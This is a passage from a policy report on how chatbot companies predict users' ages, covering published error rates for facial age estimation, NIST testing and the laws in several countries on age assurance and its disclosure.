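Ma and colleagues observe that proof of age often means collecting identifiable data from everybody, but measuring error rates requires only a sample of users. Tens of thousands of people would be enough to estimate the main rates, even for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

The company needs to keep very little data about each user in the sample. For each account, it could store the user's age in years, the country, the age of the account, the model version, the score and the resulting treatment. It would not need to keep the ID document, the exact date of birth or any conversations. But measuring error rates by language, sex or disability would require more sensitive data, so the company could not answer every question about fairness with these records alone.

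Consent is hardest to get for the minors a study most needs to include. Researchers would normally want a parent's permission before a 14-year-old took part, but asking for it might reveal an account the child had kept secret. Payment can also tempt teenagers to share more information than they otherwise would.

If the company finds a 14-year-old in the adult service, moving the account into teen mode protects the child, but teenagers who expect this have a good reason to refuse to take part. Promising to leave the account alone would improve the response rate, but it would mean knowingly leaving a child without protections, which would be hard to defend just to get a better statistic. The company could record the prediction first, correct the account immediately afterwards, and tell participants in advance that it will do so. It would lose some participants, and it should report how many.

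### Studies that infer age from text and behaviour

Academic researchers also lack accounts with known ages, so recent studies rely on invented users, very small samples or unchecked labels.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to age prediction from chats. It used a language model, with added rules for weighing evidence, to decide whether the speaker in a Chinese dialogue was under 18. The test dialogues contained hints but no direct statement of age. The system identified 90.4 percent of the minors, so its false-negative rate was 9.6 percent. Of the speakers it flagged, 93.6 percent were minors. Half the speakers in the test set were minors, so the false-positive rate was about 6 percent. If the error rates were the same on a service where 10 percent of users are minors, only about 62 percent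 of flagged users would be minors.

The added rules mostly reduced the number of adults mistaken for minors. When the researchers prompted the same model without them, it found nearly as many minors (88.2 percent) but had a false-positive rate of about 18 percent. The full system also treats a speaker as an adult when the evidence is insufficient, whereas OpenAI defaults to teen mode.

All 8,328 dialogues were synthetic, though, and the researchers labelled them according to how they had constructed them. For example, they counted a dialogue built around a school textbook as a minor's. The adult examples were deliberately difficult, which may overstate the false-positive rate for ordinary adults, but invented teenagers may still give clearer hints of their age than real ones. On 40 mostly difficult dialogues, 50 adult readers were right 72.6 percent of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues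 advise against using the output alone for high-stakes automated decisions.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) used only three writers, but they were real people with recorded ages of 17, 28 and 45. Each had handwritten an answer to an exam question about happiness, and Lee asked six language models to match the answers to the writers. The best model attributed the 17-year-old's formal, cautious answer to one of the adults in 8 percent of trials, and the worst did so in 90 percent. When the models had to guess an age without a list of choices, even the best came within three years of 17, or gave a range that included it, in only a third of trials.

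Lee chose the texts because they went against stereotype, and more than 1,000 sessions repeated the same three answers, so the study can't show how often models misjudge teenagers in general. Its finding about confidence may matter more for age prediction. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. OpenAI uses teen mode when it isn't confident about a user's age, which protects minors only if its system is less confident when it is wrong. A dedicated classifier's score may be more reliable than a chatbot's stated confidence, but outsiders can't tell without a reference sample.

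Other researchers have estimated age from social media posts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, used an OpenAI model to pick out Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. The researchers told the model to accept one direct statement of age or at least three moderate clues, such as homework and prom, and not to treat slang as sufficient evidence. They treated the output as a screening label, not as verified information about the writers. A company that tested its own model against such labels would measure only whether the two models agreed.

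Studies of voice and movement use real participants but have other limits. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children under 13 to language models that accept audio. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5 to 42.5 percent of responses, and sometimes classified the same recording as both under 13 and over 18. One model's successor refused nearly every question about age, so the old version's error rate would not have helped parents judge the new one. *A-GE* reports 91.6 percent accuracy at a threshold of 18 from five seconds of movement data, but its comparison of the sexes included only 32 underage girls. Three errors among 32 girls would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 3 to 24 percent.

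A further weakness of public reference samples is that a model may have been trained on them. *Beyond Length* (2026) found that two language models could estimate children's ages from transcripts in CHILDES, a public collection of child speech, with an average error of little more than a year. But the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had been trained on similar transcripts, and some responses named specific collections. A company also has to keep the accounts in its own reference sample out of training, or the sample will become useless.

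## What do other age-checking systems publish about their errors?

Anyone can look up error rates for facial age estimation by age, sex and region of birth. NIST, the US standards institute, measures them on millions of photographs that it keeps from developers, so nobody can train a model on those photographs. Developers also publish their own error rates, which can be much lower. Neither set of figures applies to age prediction. NIST can test any face model on the same photographs, but it can't test OpenAI's model that way because the model needs ChatGPT account histories.

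### How NIST tests face software

NIST called for voluntary submissions in September 2023 and published results for six algorithms in May 2024. Developers submit compiled software for free, and NIST runs it on its own machines without learning how it works. Under the rules in *FATE AE*, NIST publishes the developer's name with the results, so a company's poor results are public. In the conference presentation *FATE*, Hanaoka (2025) lists "sequestered datasets" among the features of these tests.

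By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had results for 33 algorithms from 20 developers. These are prototypes, so they may differ from the products that customers use. The photographs come from four US government sources:

| Image set | Where officials took the photographs | Images | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visa | Consular offices in Mexico | 6.2 million | Mostly live pictures, some photographs of prints |
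| Mugshot | Police bookings | 1.5 million | Mostly sharp and well lit |
| Application | Immigration offices | 1.1 million | Small, but well posed on a plain background |
| Border | Border crossings | 2.7 million | Webcam pictures, often dark or at an angle |

Their main measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is too high or too low. For 18- to 24-year-olds in the application photographs, it ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

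A small average error doesn't guarantee that few minors pass as adults. On those photographs, an algorithm from the Czech Technical University had an average error of 3.2 years and one from Yoti had 3.3. But Hanaoka and colleagues found that the Czech algorithm estimated 14.8 percent of the 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, compared with 6.7 percent for Yoti's. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, an algorithm from the American firm ROC had the lowest average error for several groups in February 2026 but ranked 25th on one of NIST's threshold tests.

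### Errors by age, sex and region of birth

In the threshold tests, anyone who looks younger than the challenge age (usually 25 for a legal limit of 18) must give further proof of age. A minor who passes is a false negative in this report, although NIST calls it a false positive. The table gives results for three of the algorithms at a challenge age of 25. Idemia's had the lowest false-negative rate for 17-year-olds and Hangzhuo AIlu's had the highest.

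| Group | Idemia (June 2025) | Yoti (July 2025) | Hangzhuo AIlu (March 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-year-olds who pass | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 15-year-olds who pass | 0.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| 16-year-olds who pass | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17-year-olds who pass | 1.9% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| Adults who need further proof | 14.0% | 9.2% | 4.8% |

A chatbot company could publish the same table for its own threshold. The last row matters because Idemia's software catches more minors partly by requiring proof from more adults. That row weights every age from 18 to 71 equally, so the figures for young adults would be much higher.

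The rates also depend on sex and region of birth. For Yoti's algorithm, the share of 17-year-olds who pass looks like this:

| Region of birth | Girls | Boys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| East Africa | 11% | 1.2% |
| East Asia | 12% | 2.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 5% | 0.6% |

Some of these groups are small, and the East African girls' rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, but the gap between girls and boys is far too large to be chance. Most algorithms pass more girls than boys, but one from the Lithuanian firm Neurotechnology passed 76 percent of East African boys and 39 percent of the girls. So nobody could predict from general principles which sex a given product would miss more often, and the same is probably true of software that predicts age from chats.

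The most recent trade press results are from May 2026, when Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the German firm Dermalog had the lowest share of minors passing at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7 percent with a margin of 1 point. The article doesn't give the minors' ages. If they were 17, this was a large improvement on Dermalog's January 2025 algorithm, which passed 15.2 percent of 17-year-olds in the application photographs. Software from Onfido, part of Entrust, wrongly challenged 6 percent of women and 12.8 percent of men. The article doesn't give Dermalog's error rate for adults or Onfido's for minors, so a reader can't judge either product from it.

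### A probable mistake in NIST's weighted figures

NIST also combines the rates for each age into one figure for minors:

weighted false-negative rate = sum of (population share × chance of trying × false-negative rate) ÷ sum of (population share × chance of trying)

The "chance of trying" is how likely a person of that age is to try to get past the check. Hanaoka and colleagues assume that it is 60 percent at 17 and falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each year younger, to 1.1 percent at 13. They call the model ad hoc and expect local analysts to replace it. Taking the chance of trying into account is sensible because a system's record with 17-year-olds matters more if they make most of the attempts.

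But the published results don't match the formula. The application photographs start at age 14, so there are four rates to combine. This is the calculation for Yoti's July 2025 algorithm at a challenge age of 25, treating the four ages as equally common:

| Age | False-negative rate | Weight under NIST's formula | Weight in reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1.0% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.7% | 0.14 | 0.37 |
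| 16 | 3.9% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 17 | 6.7% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Weighted rate | | 5.4% | 1.6% |

NIST's published figure is 1.6 percent. Reversing the weights also reproduces its figures at this challenge age for the other 32 algorithms, to within about a tenth of a percentage point. NIST therefore seems to have given the most weight to 14-year-olds and the least to 17-year-olds, which makes every product look safer than it would if the formula were applied correctly. For Yoti's 2023 prototype, the corrected rate at this challenge age is about 9 percent instead of 2.9 percent. NIST's figures for the prototype at challenge ages of 22 and 31 (6.9 and 0.3 percent) are probably too low as well, but the trade-off they illustrate still holds.

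The mistake doesn't affect the rates for each age. Outsiders can find it only because NIST published those rates along with the weighted figure.

### What a vendor publishes about itself

Yoti's *Facial Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) is far more detailed than anything OpenAI has published about age prediction. It gives the average error for nearly every year of age from 6 to 70, split by sex and three skin tones, from a test on 118,403 images. It also reports that 0.7 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds pass at a challenge age of 21, 0.1 percent at 25 and, after rounding, zero at 28.

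NIST's results for the model that Yoti submitted that month are much worse. At a challenge age of 25, the model passed 0.8 percent of boys and 5.6 percent of girls aged 14 to 17. Those rates are 8 and 56 times Yoti's overall figure, respectively. Yoti's figure includes 13-year-olds, who hardly ever pass, but that can account for only a small part of the difference.

Yoti attributes the gap to differences in the photographs. It trains and tests its software on selfies of 720 by 800 pixels, cropped close to the face, and its capture tool checks the lighting and pose first. NIST's application photographs are 300 by 300 pixels. In Yoti's comparison, keeping the false-negative rate for 17-year-olds to 1 percent requires a challenge age of 23 on its own images, 28 on NIST's mugshots and 32 on the application photographs.

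Independent evidence supports this explanation. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, used mobile phone pictures to test Yoti's September 2024 model on 18-year-olds and found an average error of 1.1 years. Yoti itself reported 1.2 years, and NIST, using visa photographs, found 2.63. NIST has since added a breakdown by the number of pixels between a person's pupils, and Yoti came first on that measure, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

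For someone taking a selfie on a good phone, Yoti's figures may well be closer to the truth than NIST's. But small photographs alone don't explain why girls passed seven times as often as boys, because immigration officers photographed both the same way. Yoti's test images also come from users of its own app, as do most of its training images, and a model usually does best on people who resemble those it was trained on.

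Yoti's use of success rates also makes differences between groups hard to see. It reports that it correctly places 99.6 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds with the lightest skin under 21, and 98.9 percent of those with the darkest, and concludes that there is "no discernible bias". The corresponding false-negative rates are 0.4 and 1.1 percent, so the system mistakes teenagers with the darkest skin for people 21 or older nearly three times as often as those with the lightest. Both rates are low, and without the number of teenagers in each group it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance.

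Publishing this much detail lets readers catch mistakes. Yoti's white paper gives an average error of 2.4 years overall, but 2.0 for females and 1.9 for males in the same paragraph. An overall average can't be higher than the averages for both sexes. The paper's table has 2.5 and 2.3 instead, which are consistent with 2.4. The paper also changes the meaning of "positive". On one page a true positive is a 17-year-old whom the software estimates to be under 21, and five pages later it is an adult whom the software estimates to be over 18.

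Yoti's evidence from real use is weaker than its laboratory figures. In 2022, about 99,800 shoppers at four British supermarket groups used its facial estimation or a digital ID app to buy alcohol. The retailers identified no underage sales, but they could have missed some because the technology let shoppers who looked old enough skip the ID check. Two retailers also arranged test purchases, and the system rejected every buyer. The buyers were all 18 or 19, so the tests showed that the safety margin worked but didn't measure how often a 17-year-old would pass.

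### What the face tests leave out

Neither Hanaoka and colleagues' tests nor Yoti's error rates cover disguises, cosmetics or other attempts to fool the camera. A teenager with some technical skill can also feed the software a prepared video in place of the camera's picture, though Yoti sells a tool to make this harder. The March 2026 overview *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* treats circumvention as a limit on the effectiveness of every method, so even an accurate error rate is only a lower bound on the share of determined teenagers who get through.

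NIST also leaves out repeated attempts, which could matter a lot. When its researchers ran the software on a one-minute video of one man, the estimated age varied considerably between frames, even while he sat almost still. A 17-year-old who fails a selfie check might therefore pass on the third try. Other errors persist across photographs of the same person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself daily since 2000, and the algorithms typically overestimated his age by about five years, often for the whole period. A teenager whose age is overestimated this consistently would probably pass every time. A company that allows retries should publish the share of minors who eventually pass, which NIST's single-photograph tests can't measure.

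### A vendor's error rate is not a platform's

Instagram, Sony PlayStation and OnlyFans have used facial age estimation, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. But even a perfect test of the face software wouldn't show how many minors each service treats as adults. That number also depends on who the service requires to take a selfie, which challenge age it applies and what it does when people refuse.

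Suppose that 100 minors on a social network claim to be adults. The network's own software flags 30 of them and asks each for a selfie, and the face software mistakes 1 percent of the minors it checks for adults. On average, 0.3 of the 30 pass the check, and the other 70 are never checked, so the network misses about 70 percent of the minors. It could still truthfully advertise "age checks that are 99 percent accurate for under-18s". The social network Yubo uses Yoti's software in roughly this way, to help identify profiles whose stated age seems doubtful and pass them to moderators. Yubo's false-negative rate therefore depends mostly on which profiles are flagged.

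ChatGPT and Character.AI use Persona's checks only after the age prediction. NIST's results could help outsiders estimate how many minors pass a selfie check on these services, but Persona isn't among the 20 developers in the August 2025 edition. The results don't apply to Persona's selfie checks unless it uses another firm's software.

Published error figures for facial age estimation also vary between sources. POST gives Yoti's average error for 13- to 17-year-olds as 1.3 years, whereas the July 2025 white paper gives 1.1. Citing the Home Office, POST also gives an error of about 2.5 years for the best systems between ages 16 and 18, and says accuracy is lowest around those ages. In Yoti's own test, 16- and 17-year-olds have the smallest errors of any age, at 0.9 years. Differences in the photographs may explain this disagreement too, but a service would have very different safety margins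 depending on which source it used to choose a challenge age. POST also says that evidence from real-world use remains limited, particularly at the under-18 threshold.

### Trials and standards

The Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) took a broader approach than NIST and published test reports on individual vendors. Its 23-page report on Yoti's age estimation lists the firm's certifications and its participation in NIST's tests, and rates the technology's readiness on a scale that starts at basic research and moves up through applied research and proof of concept. A government deciding whether it can require age checks needs to know whether working products exist. But a readiness rating doesn't show how accurate a product is, because a product can be mature, certified and in daily use and still miss a tenth of 17-year-olds.

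Certificates have a similar limit. Yoti has a report from one of the four largest auditing firms confirming that its age checks follow PAS 1296, a British code of practice. The report is useful evidence about how the company operates, but it doesn't replace an error rate.

Technical standards could make such rates comparable between companies. ISO/IEC 27566 is the international standard for age assurance. According to Hanaoka and colleagues, Part 1 provides the framework and vocabulary, Part 2 covers architecture and interoperability, and Part 3 covers benchmarking and analysis. ISO/IEC published Part 1 in 2025, but the rules for measuring errors belong in Part 3. A company that claims to follow ISO/IEC 27566 should therefore name the part, because using the right vocabulary is a much weaker achievement than passing a benchmark. IEEE 2089, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE,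 offers good practice for designing digital services that affect children, a wider subject than error rates. OpenAI named neither standard when it claimed to perform to industry standards.

A study for the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, comes closer to a usable list of what to publish. It proposes a simple public indicator of accuracy and a statement giving the mean absolute error, the spread of the errors, the true- and false-positive rates, the positive predictive value and "outcome error parity", a measure of whether errors fall equally on different groups. Each technology would be assessed at a stated age limit. The study leaves the ranges for the simple indicator to further research and consultation.

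The first two items suit software that estimates an age in years, but they may be meaningless for a model that only scores how likely a user is to be under 18. The other items apply unchanged to ChatGPT and Character.AI. Publishing the positive predictive value would also push a company to disclose what share of its users are minors.

### Photographs and account histories

NIST can compare 33 algorithms because it can test them all on the same photographs. It needs only the software from the developers, and it can reuse old pictures. By running new algorithms on the visa photographs from its 2014 study, it found that the lowest average error had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1.

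Account histories can't be reused in this way. Character.AI's model uses the characters a user chooses, so a ChatGPT history would be of little use for testing it. Histories also go out of date, whereas a 2014 photo of a 17-year-old is still a fair test of facial age estimation. ChatGPT can now send teenagers to Study Mode, so teenagers' accounts from 2025 would no longer resemble the accounts its model processes today.

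NIST never gives developers its photographs, so they can't train on them. An outside tester couldn't withhold ChatGPT histories from OpenAI, because OpenAI recorded them. The tester could withhold only the users' true ages, which it would have to collect independently.

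## What do laws and regulators already require companies to disclose?

None of the laws described below clearly requires OpenAI or Character.AI to publish the error rates of their age prediction. New York's accuracy minimums for age checks, which take effect in January 2027, come closest, but they apply to social media. From the same month, California will require chatbot companies to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, but it won't require them to measure how often they get ages wrong. The European Union will give auditors and researchers a legal way to access ChatGPT's data, but OpenAI won't be required to have an error rate ready for them.

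### New York's limits on errors

New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars social media platforms from showing minors personalized feeds, or notifying them at night, without a parent's consent. The state's attorney general released the final rules on 28 July 2026, and the Act takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). Before showing an adult such a feed, a platform has to establish that the person is an adult.

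ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains that the rules leave the choice of technology open but set out how to judge whether a method is good enough. Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act* reports that the method must have a low false-positive rate and detect at least 98 percent of attempts to get around it. The false-positive limit almost certainly applies to minors who pass as adults, which this report calls false negatives. NIST's tests of face software do not cover attempts to get around the method.

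The proposed version of the rules also required an annual certification. Mondaq's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe* describes a testing regime with "false positive or false negative rate reporting requirements" and a requirement that platforms keep records for at least ten years. If the "or" is accurate, a platform could report only the lower of the two rates.

Strict limits on how many minors a system may miss can also lead it to block adults. KGI (2025), a research institute at Georgetown University, raised this problem in its comments on the proposal, noting high error rates for some methods and suggesting ways to balance accuracy against keeping services available.

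New York's rules cover platforms on which an "addictive feed" is a significant part of the service. ChatGPT answers prompts, so the rules probably don't cover it. Character.AI's status is less clear, because it added a scrolling social feed in 2025. Even if the rules apply to that feed, they may not necessarily apply to the company's decision about who gets open-ended chat.

### How California's chatbot companies will determine age

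California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is aimed at chatbots. Lawmakers called it Adam's Law, after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI supported the bill and told Newsom in a letter that it backed the requirements to determine users' ages and undergo independent audits (OpenAI, 2026).

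The law applies to "companion chatbots", which give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT mainly as a companion, but in its letter it discusses the bill as a set of rules for ChatGPT, so it seems to expect the law to apply.

Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company can either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that determines ages must start with a signal from the user's device. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), parents who set up a phone or computer for a child will be able, from 2027, to make it send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, or at least 18. The bracket comes from a birth date or age that someone typed in, so it is age declaration. A 15-year-old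 using a laptop that a parent set up for their own use could appear to every app as an adult.

That makes OpenAI's prediction secondary evidence. The law that created the signals, as passed in 2025, required developers to rely on the signal unless they had "clear and convincing" internal information that the user was a different age. CalMatters' *AB 1856* (2026) records an amendment to that law in September 2026. In the earlier example with 1,000 accounts, a third of the flagged accounts belonged to adults, so a flag alone is not obviously clear and convincing. Under the 2025 wording, a company would need to know its positive predictive value before it could say when a prediction should override the device's signal.

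If the signal doesn't establish someone's age, SB 1119 directs the company to determine it under SB 976, the state's law on addictive social media feeds. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) explains that from 2027, SB 976 lets a platform offer such feeds to someone it has "reasonably determined" is not a minor. The California Attorney General has proposed requiring the age check to be testable, with quantifiable results that show "the rate of the method's accuracy". The deadline for adopting the regulations is 1 January 2027.

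California could therefore require some chatbot companies to use a method with a measured accuracy, if the final regulations keep this wording and the state applies it to chatbots that have no feed. Outsiders would still need more than a single accuracy figure, because a method can have high overall accuracy and a high false-negative rate.

### What California will publish and audit

A company that admits minors has to publish a child safety policy that describes, at a high level, how it identifies likely children and what it does next. OpenAI's help page already covers much of this. If a company prohibits minors, it has to publish only a high-level description of its age assurance. Neither document has to include an error rate.

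The law also requires an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later. After that, a company needs an audit every two years and before any substantial change that increases the risk to children. The results go to different people in different amounts:

| Document | Who gets it |
| --- | --- |
| Full audit report | The company; the attorney general on request and "for cause", with redactions |
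| Summary of the findings | The attorney general, within 30 business days |
| High-level summary | The public, on the company's website, within 90 days |

The auditor checks whether the company has set up and followed policies to comply with the law. The auditor's report must also document tests of how well the company's safeguards work. If age prediction counts as a safeguard, the auditor would have to describe any tests of it and could ask for the results. But a company that had never measured its false-negative rate wouldn't have to start measuring it.

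Character.AI might avoid the audit. The duty applies only to companies that allow child users, so a company that bans minors from its companion chatbots is exempt. A service with a ban arguably needs the audit more, because a minor it mistakes for an adult gets none of the protections designed for children. Character.AI would qualify for this exemption if the features it still offers to under-18s don't count as companion chatbots. It may also qualify for a second exemption, which lasts until 2032 and covers companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

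The audit section has two versions. The shorter one applies if AB 1405, a bill to create a state registry of AI auditors, is in effect by 1 January 2027. It omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence and competence, presumably because AB 1405 would supply them. Both versions cover age determination in the same way, so the registry could affect who audits a company's age prediction but wouldn't require anyone to measure its errors.

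An earlier draft would have let more people see the audit results. As of June 2026, it required annual audits and allowed the state's attorney general to share reports with researchers under confidentiality agreements, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). It would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymized, aggregated audit data. The enacted law has neither provision. GovBuddy's summary still mentions an annual public report on the audits, but the text below it doesn't require one. The Legislature says in the law that confidentiality is necessary to protect companies' proprietary information.

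Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over several of the protections if their child suffers actual harm, but not over the duty to determine age. If ChatGPT classified a child as an adult, the parent would have to argue that OpenAI had failed to provide one of those protections.

### The ballot measure that came first

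SB 1119 grew partly out of the age assurance proposal that OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced in January 2026. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required AI companies to apply safeguards when they couldn't determine a user's age. That default closely resembles OpenAI's existing policy.

LAist reports that two California advocacy groups argued in a letter to lawmakers that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and that its focus on "severe harms" was too narrow. Other critics wanted the rules to go through the normal legislative process. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had halted the effort by July, according to the Assembly committee, and the Legislature used the proposal as a framework for SB 1119 and a parallel bill.

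### When does a company "know" that a user is a minor?

The protections in many American laws apply when a company knows that a particular user is a child, regardless of how often the company is wrong about age. COPPA, the federal privacy law for children under 13, uses this "actual knowledge" standard. A broader standard, "constructive knowledge", also covers cases in which the company should have known.

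"Willful disregard" falls between the two. It generally means that a company has strong signs of a user's age and chooses not to look further, but states define it differently. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that actual knowledge under COPPA includes willful disregard, and quoted the Supreme Court on people who "know enough to blind themselves" to the facts. Under the Florida attorney general's more concrete definition, a company disregards a user's age if the facts should have made it question whether the user was a child and it then failed to carry out reasonable age verification.

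The standard could be hard to apply to ChatGPT. In Common Sense Media's test, accounts stayed in the adult service after testers said they were 13. A prosecutor using Florida's definition could argue that the testers' statements should have prompted a check, and OpenAI could reply that it was waiting for other signals.

A model's score raises a similar problem. Suppose a company finds that 40 percent of the accounts just below its threshold belong to minors. It still wouldn't know that any particular user was a minor, so it might not have actual knowledge. But leaving all of those users in the adult service without a further check looks more like willful disregard.

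Since October 2025, Colorado's privacy law has given extra protection to everyone under 18. The protection applies when a company "actually knows or willfully disregards" that a user is a minor. The law doesn't require age checks. A company that estimates ages in a commercially reasonable way isn't liable for getting one wrong, but the law doesn't define "commercially reasonable" by an error rate. OpenAI could try to meet that test by citing its claim to perform to industry standards, and a court would then have to ask what those standards were.

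California replaces this uncertainty with a fixed rule for device signals. A developer that receives a signal is deemed to have actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it "willfully disregards the signal", in the words of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The company therefore can't claim ignorance after a phone has signaled that a user is a child. But if the signal is wrong, the company can also be deemed to know that a 14-year-old is an adult.

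Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that the law on device signals doesn't specify what a developer should do with the age it receives. SB 1119 specifies this for companion chatbots. It also repeals the state's earlier chatbot duties that applied only when a company knew a user was a minor. From 2027, a company in California can't avoid the question of whether a user is a minor by never asking their age, but it still doesn't have to find out how often it gets ages wrong.

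### The FTC's orders to seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI to provide information about their chatbots. It issued the orders under its 6(b) authority, which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Holyoak, who had pushed for the study, wanted it to examine how companion chatbots affect children's relationships and mental health.

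The orders also cover how companies enforce their age restrictions, so the FTC may have received internal error rates. It can compel a company to answer, which no journalist or outside tester can do. As of early October 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings. These studies can take years. In December 2020, it ordered nine social media and video companies to provide data, and it published its staff report in September 2024.

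### ChatGPT as a European search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. OpenAI has four months to comply.

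ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025, well above the 45 million threshold for the EU's risk rules. The latest figure is 159.1 million (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). It was less clear whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it should. Character.AI is too small for these rules if it still has only about 20 million users worldwide.

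The search engine designation affects which rules on minors apply to ChatGPT. Article 28 of the DSA requires *online platforms* to protect minors, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines explain how. The guidelines list accuracy, reliability and robustness among the criteria for age assurance but set no maximum error rate. Search engines are a separate category in the Act, so this designation alone would not make the article or the guidelines directly binding on ChatGPT.

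OpenAI instead has to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which include risks to minors and to the rights of the child. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, and the Act names age verification as one option. To assess these risks thoroughly, OpenAI would have to estimate how many minors ChatGPT treats as adults, but the Act doesn't mention that figure.

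The DSA gives outsiders more access than California does:

- The Commission can make OpenAI explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them.
- Independent auditors examine the company at least once a year. OpenAI has to publish their report and its own risk assessment, although it can remove confidential information. On the timetable of earlier designations, the first reports would appear in 2028.
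- Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request data to study systemic risks. They could ask for age predictions, while OpenAI could object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish "the possible rate of error" of the automated tools they use for content moderation. Age prediction probably doesn't qualify, because it classifies people rather than content. Still, the requirement shows that European lawmakers were willing to make companies publish error rates for automated decisions.

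Italy has gone further in requiring age checks than in requiring disclosure. The 2023 order from its data protection authority didn't set a maximum error rate for OpenAI's age checks. OpenAI now warns users in Italy that Persona may ask for both a live selfie and a government ID. Requiring stronger evidence probably reduces errors, but it doesn't reveal how many there were before or how many remain.

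### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act requires some services to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material. Under January 2025 guidance from the regulator Ofcom, a method must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Ofcom considered setting numerical thresholds but decided not to at that stage. Biometric Update's *New York's proposed age assurance rules 'clearest and smartest' to emerge* identifies minimum performance levels as what is missing from the British legislation.

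Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on its features. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act can cover services where users share chatbots they have made, as they do on Character.AI, and tools that search several websites. Covered services must keep written records of their risk assessments and the measures they take to protect children. Publishers of pornography must also describe their age checks in a public statement. A company could keep all these records without including an error rate, though Ofcom has the power to ask for one.

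In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that cover AI companions. Since March 2026, companies whose chatbots can produce sexual content or other material unsuitable for children have had to use "appropriate" age assurance. The codes don't set a maximum share of minors that "appropriate" age assurance may miss.

eSafety also sent legal notices in October 2025 to Character.AI and three smaller companion companies, which had to explain how they protect children. As with the FTC's orders, the answers go to the regulator, which decides what to make public. OpenAI wasn't among the four.

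### Where the law requires a number

The table is current as of early October 2026. California's SB 976 regulations were still only proposed in May, and the New York entry on who sees the results comes from that state's proposed rules.

| Regime | Covers chatbots? | Numerical error rate required? | Undefined standard | Who sees the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, SAFE for Kids rules | Only if they have an "addictive feed" | Yes | None for accuracy | Certifier |
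| California, SB 1119 | Yes | No | "Determine the age" | Auditor; summaries for the attorney general and public |
| California, proposed SB 976 rules | Possibly, through SB 1119 | A rate of accuracy | "Reasonably determined" | Not settled |
| Colorado, privacy law | Yes | No | "Commercially reasonable" | No routine reporting |
| FTC, 2025 orders | Seven companies | No general duty | None set | FTC |
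| EU, Digital Services Act | ChatGPT | No | "Effective" measures | Commission, auditors, vetted researchers; redacted reports for the public |
| Italy, 2023 order | ChatGPT | No | An age verification plan | Data protection authority |
| Britain, Online Safety Act | Some | No | "Highly effective" | Ofcom |
| Australia, codes and notices | AI companions | No | "Appropriate" | eSafety |

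## What access would auditors need, and what are the objections?

An auditor could measure both of ChatGPT's error rates without seeing the prediction model. It would need a group of users whose ages it had checked, and the age category ChatGPT had given each of them. If the auditor had less access, the company would choose too much of the evidence. More access would also let the auditor check whether the company had made an exception for the test. Companies have some good reasons to keep thresholds and signal weights private, but those reasons don't apply to the error rates.

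### What OpenAI's critics want to know

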